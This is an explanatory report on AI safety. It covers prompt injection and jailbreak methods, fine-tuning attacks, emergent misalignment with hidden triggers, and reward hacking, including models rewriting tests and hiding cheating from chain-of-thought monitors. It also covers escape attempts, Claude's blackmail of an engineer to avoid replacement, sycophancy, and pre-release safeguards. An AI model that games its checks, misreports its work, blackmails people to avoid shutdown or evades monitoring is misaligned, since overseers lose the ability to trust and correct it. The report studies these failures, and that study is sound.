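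The last row of the table is the harshest test, and Anthropic considers it more permissive than real conditions. Gray Swan trained an attacking model on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 tries at each. An extra safeguard that inspects material before the target model acts on it reduced the share of successful tries from 56.87% to 12.80%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguard.

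Another safeguard caused much of this weakness. When a classifier flags a request that may involve dangerous cyber or biology work, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system did this with about 64% of the requests in this test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might also have failed on some of the rest, because the classifier may have passed on the harder cases. But the result shows that a fix for one danger can make another worse, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

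OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In its own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra has since resisted 99.79% of attacks on third-party content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's test. Neither company presents these gains as a complete solution.

Other defences limit what a deceived model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a system that divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software follows the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and can block actions such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email. The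 system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

That is a small drawback for routine office work, so omitting such protection there is partly a lag in deployment. The protection suits open-ended browsing less well, because the agent often has to change its plan in response to what it reads. For browsing, the lag is still in developing a better-suited method. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out where possible, give it narrow instructions, and check each confirmation request, which leaves part of the protection to the user.

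### Longer inputs

At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could take in a million, enough for several novels. Users could then give a model whole reports or long collections of examples. A model can learn a task from examples in its input without retraining, and it usually does better with more of them.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, showed that the same ability could be used to overcome models' refusals. The attack filled a long input with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then ended with a real harmful question. A handful of examples had little effect, but with up to 256, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 2, often continued the pattern and answered.

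The effect grew in a regular way. For $n$ examples, the researchers' results roughly followed

$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give the harmful answer, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Training the model to refuse raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$, the rate at which further examples weakened the refusal. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and training doubles $C$, the attacker needs four times as many examples to make the harmful answer as likely as before, and a longer input has room for them. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, so the researchers couldn't easily remove the weakness without harming a useful ability. Larger models, which learn faster from examples, tended to be more vulnerable.

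Limiting the length of inputs would have stopped the attack but also removed the new ability. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In one test, adding warnings around the user's text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic told other developers about the weakness before publishing and put mitigations on its own systems. It had sold a model that accepted 100,000 tokens since May 2023, so long inputs had been in public use for about eleven months when the study appeared.

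Later work suggests that this fix can be made more durable. Ackerman and Panickssery found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) that further training and cleaning the input each helped a little, and that together they greatly weakened the attack while still letting the model learn from harmless examples. This is good evidence about long runs of invented dialogue, but other ways of using a long conversation to wear down a refusal remain open.

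### Attack strings written by a program

The jailbreaks of 2022 and early 2023 came from people trying wordings by hand. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program used the parameters of open-weight models to find strings of characters, mostly gibberish, that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. Strings found on open models also worked on closed ones. In the most successful set-up, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 87.9% of test requests and GPT-4 to 53.6%, but Claude 2 to only 2.1%.

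The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic blocked the strings in the paper. Wired reported this within days, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that still worked on ChatGPT and on Google's chatbot, Bard. He said the team had thousands. The program could produce new strings after a company blocked the ones it knew about.

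A more general defence relied on the strings being gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, published that September, showed that a filter measuring how improbable a text is could catch them. By October other researchers had programs that wrote fluent attacks, which such a filter would miss. A stronger defence took about eighteen months. In early 2025 Anthropic published classifiers that withstood thousands of hours of attack, but they protected against only a narrow group of dangers, chiefly chemical and biological weapons.

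Automated attacks also exposed weaknesses in defences that had seemed effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The general failure had still not been fixed in 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse. Matt Fredrikson, another author of the 2023 paper, said guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". Some loopholes stay open because closing them would also hinder legitimate users. LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences,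 and many people do test networks for a living. This loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it.

### Customers' own training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, for instance to make it write in a company's style. OpenAI began offering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then its main inexpensive model, on 22 August 2023, and screened customers' training data for harmful material. Within seven weeks, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that, despite this screening, fine-tuning on ten examples for less than 20 cents removed most of the model's refusals.

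Customers could also weaken refusals by accident. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful test requests it fulfilled rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a model starts either to decline or to help, so a little further training can undo the change.

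Mixing examples of refusals into a customer's data reduced the damage but did not remove it. Screening the data has limits too. Danny Halawi and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that an attacker could teach GPT-4 a code using examples that each looked harmless. The fine-tuned model then followed 99% of harmful instructions written in that code. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it said it was also running automated safety tests on the finished models and monitoring their use. These measures give OpenAI more chances to catch a problem, and it can withdraw a customer's model if it finds one.

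None of this applies once people have downloaded a model. The Spokesman-Review reports that a tool called Heretic now removes an open-weight model's refusals with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, said the job had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. The fixes for closed models are partial, but their makers can keep adding to them.

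### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should rule over humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored.

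The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it to teach a class on security. That copy did not give the hostile answers. The hostility apparently came from the character implied by slipping bad code to someone who had not asked for it, rather than from the code itself. The effect also differs from a loss of refusals, because the model that gave hostile answers still refused most openly harmful requests, and refused far more of them than a model fine-tuned to comply.

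In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* a pattern of internal activity linked to the behaviour. The pattern was most active on text spoken by morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it made the misbehaviour more or less common. In their test, further training on only about 120 examples of good code brought an affected model's hostile answers back to zero.

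So a repair followed the discovery within four months. Prevention is harder because nobody can yet reliably predict which narrow training sets will have broad effects. A repair also helps only if someone notices the fault. Betley and colleagues trained another version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave hostile answers to unrelated questions almost only when the phrase was present, so a developer who did not know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

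## What happened when training made models better at earning reward?

A model can learn bad habits from bad examples, as when a customer fine-tunes it on insecure code. It can also learn them without bad examples during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the developer scores the model's own attempts. The model learns whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developer wanted.

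The score may measure approval from users or from a reward model like InstructGPT's, or it may come from an automatic check, such as running a program against a set of tests. Automatic checks became central with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. These checks cost very little, so a developer can have a model attempt a huge number of tasks.

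### Why stronger training finds more shortcuts

A check only approximates what the developer wants. If the tests run a program on ten inputs, a program that stores the ten right answers will pass.

Suppose a model can either solve such a task honestly or cheat. In a simple mathematical model of training, each round multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by

$$e^{\eta(c-h)}$$

Here $c$ is the chance that cheating passes the check, $h$ is the chance that honest work passes, and $\eta$ sets how strongly each round changes the model. If $\eta = 1$, cheating passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 30% of the time, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows about 1.8-fold per round. A model that began with one cheat for every 1,000 honest attempts would cheat more than half the time after 12 rounds. If honest work passed 95% of the time instead, cheating would become rarer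 with each round.

Hard tasks encourage cheating, and impossible ones encourage it most. A better model solves more tasks honestly, but it also finds loopholes that a weaker one would never have tried, and training can only reinforce what the model tries. Developers also give better models harder tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It came out in December 2026, more than two years after the preview of o1, and describes a debate still dominated by qualitative arguments.

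### Models that rewrote the tests

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a reasoning model often wrote out plans to subvert its tasks. During a training run, they had GPT-4o read this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, and it was much better at spotting cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Three months later METR, an organisation that tests how well models work on their own, published examples from OpenAI's o3. One task was to write fast code for a graphics chip. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already stored. The code also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to run almost instantly.

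METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, or about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated every time. The second set was harder, and o3 could read the whole scoring program there. These rates come from a version that OpenAI gave METR before release, though METR saw similar behaviour in the released one. The rates may be too low, because when METR compared its two ways of finding cheats on an older model, each missed cases that the other caught.

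Reward hacking in older systems looked like a failure to understand the task. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program had no concept of a race, and it circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing. o3, however, seemed to understand what its users wanted. METR showed it the plan for the graphics-chip task and asked ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

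Changing the instructions, the quickest fix, barely helped. METR told o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived, so o3 may not have treated the stakes as real.

METR also saw cheating in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both companies soon reported progress. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. OpenAI reported progress on a related fault: 2.1% of GPT-5's answers misled users about what the model had done, down from 4.8% of o3's. Each company measured its own models on its own tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*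 that researchers have discovered most known cases after the fact, in leading commercial systems where controlled study is impractical.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing measurement

The improvement did not last at OpenAI. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

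METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate for Sol depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
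|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI shared.

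So a safety failure had made it hard to tell whether capabilities had jumped. That matters because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by measuring what it can do.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning, had caught incidents through internal monitoring, and had told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would therefore probably notice worse tendencies too. It added that it might worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

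Sol was one of several cases. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system, within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models broke those rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for a test's answers.

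### How a penalty can hide cheating

In 2025, METR warned against trying to stop cheating by having a second model watch for it during training and lowering the score whenever it finds some. The penalty applies only to cheating that the monitor catches, so training may favour subtler cheating over honest work.

Google has since published figures from an accident of this kind. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

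If there were 1,000 cheats at the start and their number also rose by 26%, to 1,260, the unmentioned cheats would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The cheats that the model discussed would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a drop of more than half and could have concluded that the penalty was working.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model's talk of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and played no part in any model Google released, so it offers limited evidence about Google's products.

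Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The commentator Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's wider policy of avoiding using its monitors' findings as a training signal. Google does use them to find and close loopholes in its training tasks. The policy keeps the figures meaningful, although training on the findings would quickly make them look better.

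### Repairing the tasks instead

METR also recommended closing loopholes. If a model finds a way to fool the scoring program, the developer can repair the program so that the cheat no longer earns reward. This takes a lot of work, and Anthropic fell behind on it in 2026.

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that in February, during the training of Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. The model had also learned to exploit a reward Anthropic had added to make it more honest, piling up warnings and qualifications to raise its score. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training tasks before continuing.

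By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its tools and staff could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. More than 10% of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, had some problem. Human reviewers had dismissed some accurate warnings as false alarms. Anthropic knew how to check tasks for loopholes but had not kept up with the volume, so much of this lag was in applying known checks.

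Anthropic also tested what happens without the repairs by training a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had found ways to cheat. In simulations, this model tried to escape its confinement, alter its own reward and evade monitoring. Anthropic's commercial models did none of this in the same tests.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a deliberately corrupted model that behaved no worse than an ordinary one on requests unrelated to grading, and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved when researchers told it that it would be graded and gave it access to a visible grading program. This fault is narrower than the general hostility Betley and colleagues found after training on insecure code. But it is harder to find, because the model would have passed a safety test that showed no sign of a grader.

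### Did the cheating stop?

Some of the latest models cheat much less. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which limits what such results show.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that OpenAI could have corrected so much in the less than two months between the two releases. It argues that OpenAI probably trained both models in similar ways, so OpenAI would have needed new techniques that it had not used, or had not got to work, on Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and suggests that some of Astra's apparent good behaviour could itself be a warning sign. Both arguments are about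 what outsiders can't see, and neither post has evidence of Astra cheating in secret.

In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published independent figures on how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan (2026) also lists GPT-6 Astra itself among the models with the lowest rates, all below 10%.

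Gray Swan's results are better evidence than a developer's own report. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them, and it pays for its public tests itself, although AI companies also hire it to run private ones. The results make it hard to argue that OpenAI's models improved only on OpenAI's own tests. However, Gray Swan may have missed some cheating, and some models may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested.

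Some developers have found ways to make this behaviour rare, while others were still selling models that cheated in about half of these runs or more.

Even the lowest rate is not negligible. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent that met 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

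### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

User approval can be as easy for a model to exploit as a faulty test. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

The user ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by one point on the main signal and raises it by two on the user signal. Training will favour flattery once the user signal has more than half the weight of the main one.

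Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

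The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. The first fix, a reworded system prompt, followed late on Sunday night, and the rollback ran from Monday 28 April until about Tuesday. The exposure time was thus about three days. That is short, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

On 2 May OpenAI said it would start treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It would also add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even small updates. It had released this one without notice because it expected the effect to be subtle.

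The flattery could be dangerous as well as irritating. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not made this use a main concern.

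In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. The son died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so if the parents are right, GPT-4o already had a serious fault that the rollback did not fix.

The rollback removed the new excess of flattery, but not necessarily the underlying tendency. A more lasting repair came only with GPT-5, released that August, more than three months after the rollback. OpenAI said it showed substantial improvements on flattery. Such comparisons between models still need care. When Google published its flattery results for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Zvi complained that it had switched between older models so that Argon always came out ahead.

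### The blackmail tests

A model can also pursue a goal in ways nobody would approve of, as Anthropic found while testing Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from training on rewards, but attempts to fix it raised the same question as attempts to fix cheating.

In the test, Claude was an assistant at a fictional company with access to its email. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude with another model, and others that the engineer in charge of this was having an affair (set-up quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. According to the model's system card, it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

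Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Claude little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. When other options existed, Claude preferred milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email. The 84% rate therefore applies to a contrived dilemma, not ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, and models from every developer sometimes chose blackmail or other harmful acts.

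Claude's behaviour also depended on whether it believed the story. In one version of the experiment, it blackmailed the fictional executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A later drop in blackmail could therefore come from better values or from better recognition of tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Claude 4 models were the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. That assessment revealed the problem before release, but Anthropic did not adequately fix it in time. Anthropic's version for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*, says the results made it clear that the company had to improve its safety training.

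By May 2026, later training had reduced the blackmail rate to zero in 50,000 simulated runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate in that test is very likely below 0.006%. Few fixes for misbehaviour have such strong statistical support. Anthropic nevertheless cautioned that the improvement might not carry over to situations unlike the test, about which the 50,000 runs provide little evidence.

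Two months later Anthropic published examples of this. It described agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. Researchers had searched a wide range of simulated jobs for places where an agent's failure would do harm, so the examples don't show how common these failures are. None of the examples involved blackmail, and a developer who kept rerunning the original test would have found nothing wrong.

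## When were safeguards in place before release?

Claude Opus 4, the model from the blackmail tests, was released with a new safeguard already in place to block help with biological weapons. Other releases since then have also had safeguards in place first, and in 2026 safety concerns delayed or prevented the public release of several models. These cases are the best evidence against the idea that safety measures always come later. Nearly all of them concern biology or hacking, where developers had written down in advance what they would do.

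### Promises made in advance

Developers set capability thresholds before they have a model that reaches them, so each threshold is in effect a promise about a future release. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but only nine of them set capability thresholds. A slightly different group of nine said when they would hold back a release, and eight said when they would stop developing a model.

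A model reaches Anthropic's weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. It promises safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, which means the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level by creating a new kind of route to severe harm, OpenAI promises safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release.

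The companies judge their own compliance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. A California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they still choose the thresholds.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Nobody can run a trial in which novices build a real weapon, so developers use proxies, such as questions about laboratory work or exercises in acquiring a harmless stand-in. A developer can rule out the danger if a model fails easy proxies, but a pass is ambiguous because the model might still be unable to get a novice through the whole process. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) observes that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer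 it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the developer. It required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. The policy therefore brought in safeguards earlier, when Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, so switching them on is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

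### Biology in 2025

Anthropic first applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4. It had decided to protect the model more strongly after testing its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell below the threshold but had improved on weapons-related tasks. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic released it in May 2025 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, without having determined that the model needed them. The company wanted the protections in place before they became necessary, and it expected their first version to need debugging.

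The main protection was a pair of classifiers, one checking what the user sends and the other what Opus 4 writes. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that may be permissible but relate to the danger. It then had a language model generate example requests and answers of each kind, and trained the classifiers on these to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones. Checking answers as well as requests helps because a useful answer to a disguised question has to contain the dangerous information, even when the question looks harmless.

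In Anthropic's published tests of an earlier version of its classifiers, 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against a model with them. The classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing required by about 24%. Anthropic says it reduced false alarms significantly before launch. It also paid outsiders to look for flaws. They and other testers found a small number of possible jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found remedies for them.

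At launch, the classifiers deliberately covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so an attacker needs a jailbreak that works repeatedly. Because Anthropic assumed that somebody would eventually find one, slower and more accurate monitors search past conversations for successful attacks. When they find one, a language model writes many variations of it for retraining the classifiers. Anthropic aimed to do this within days or weeks. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the assumption that somebody would find such a jailbreak.

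ASL-3 also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the parameters are so large, copying them under this limit would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice the theft.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High for biology from the start. The model could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level.

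Both safeguards were in place by public release. But in May 2025, critics noticed that Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment. Its 2023 policy had committed it to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3, including the warning signs that would show a model was getting close. The policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not include such detailed warning signs. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that changes need board approval. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That answers part of the criticism, but the thresholds were less specific than what the company had originally promised. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its list of policy versions, where few people were likely to see it.

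### Hacking in 2026

The next set of cases began when models became good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The table gives the delays. The GPT-5.6 entry is imprecise because the model's preview and general release overlapped over the summer.

| Model | Held back or withdrawn | General release | Delay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | None, but the comparable Fable 5 came out on 9 June | About two months | Anthropic |
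| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June, three days after release | 1 July | 19 days | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Summer 2026 | Weeks | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | 27 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | None | Cancelled | OpenAI |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic suspected early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. It spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff on 24 February, a check it had not done for earlier models. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without help. In April, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

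Anthropic had an access limit and biology classifiers ready, but it did not yet have a way to reliably block hacking while letting the public use the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the company's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. He thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. The restriction prevented public exposure only by withholding the whole model, including capabilities unrelated to hacking.

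Anthropic's safety policy did not require these restrictions, according to a footnote in the model's system card. The company had rewritten the policy that February to put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. The best-known case of a company holding back a model therefore resulted from a decision made at the time rather than an earlier commitment, and the company was equally free not to restrict the model.

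The system card also gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic fully knew what the model could do. Late in testing, staff discovered oversights that could have led them to underestimate its capabilities. Mythos Preview had also reached the limit of what many of the company's most objective tests could measure, so the assessment relied more on judgement.

The group with access grew quickly. 9to5Mac (2026) reported on 2 June that Glasswing was expanding to around 200 organisations. Anthropic announced that expansion a week before it made the general release. In the announcement, it wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

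### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, had its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that, with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, so in ordinary use the public got the improvement in general ability but not in hacking.

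Anthropic said the safeguards were now robust enough. Perhaps the statement a week earlier was loosely worded and the work was nearly finished, since Anthropic had doubled the staff on it in the month before launch. Outsiders had to trust Anthropic about the change, though there was some independent testing. Outside bounty hunters worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One external partner tried harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule one out.

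The first problem emerged within three days. Amazon researchers had found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Techzine reports that they simply asked the model to fix the code. Programmers make this request many times a day, so it is hard to block, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

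Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the order gave no details of the concern, and that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

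If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Techzine also judged the bypass minor at most, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. Techzine is otherwise critical of Anthropic, accusing it of trying to write the industry's rules to suit itself. The government did not publish its case, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

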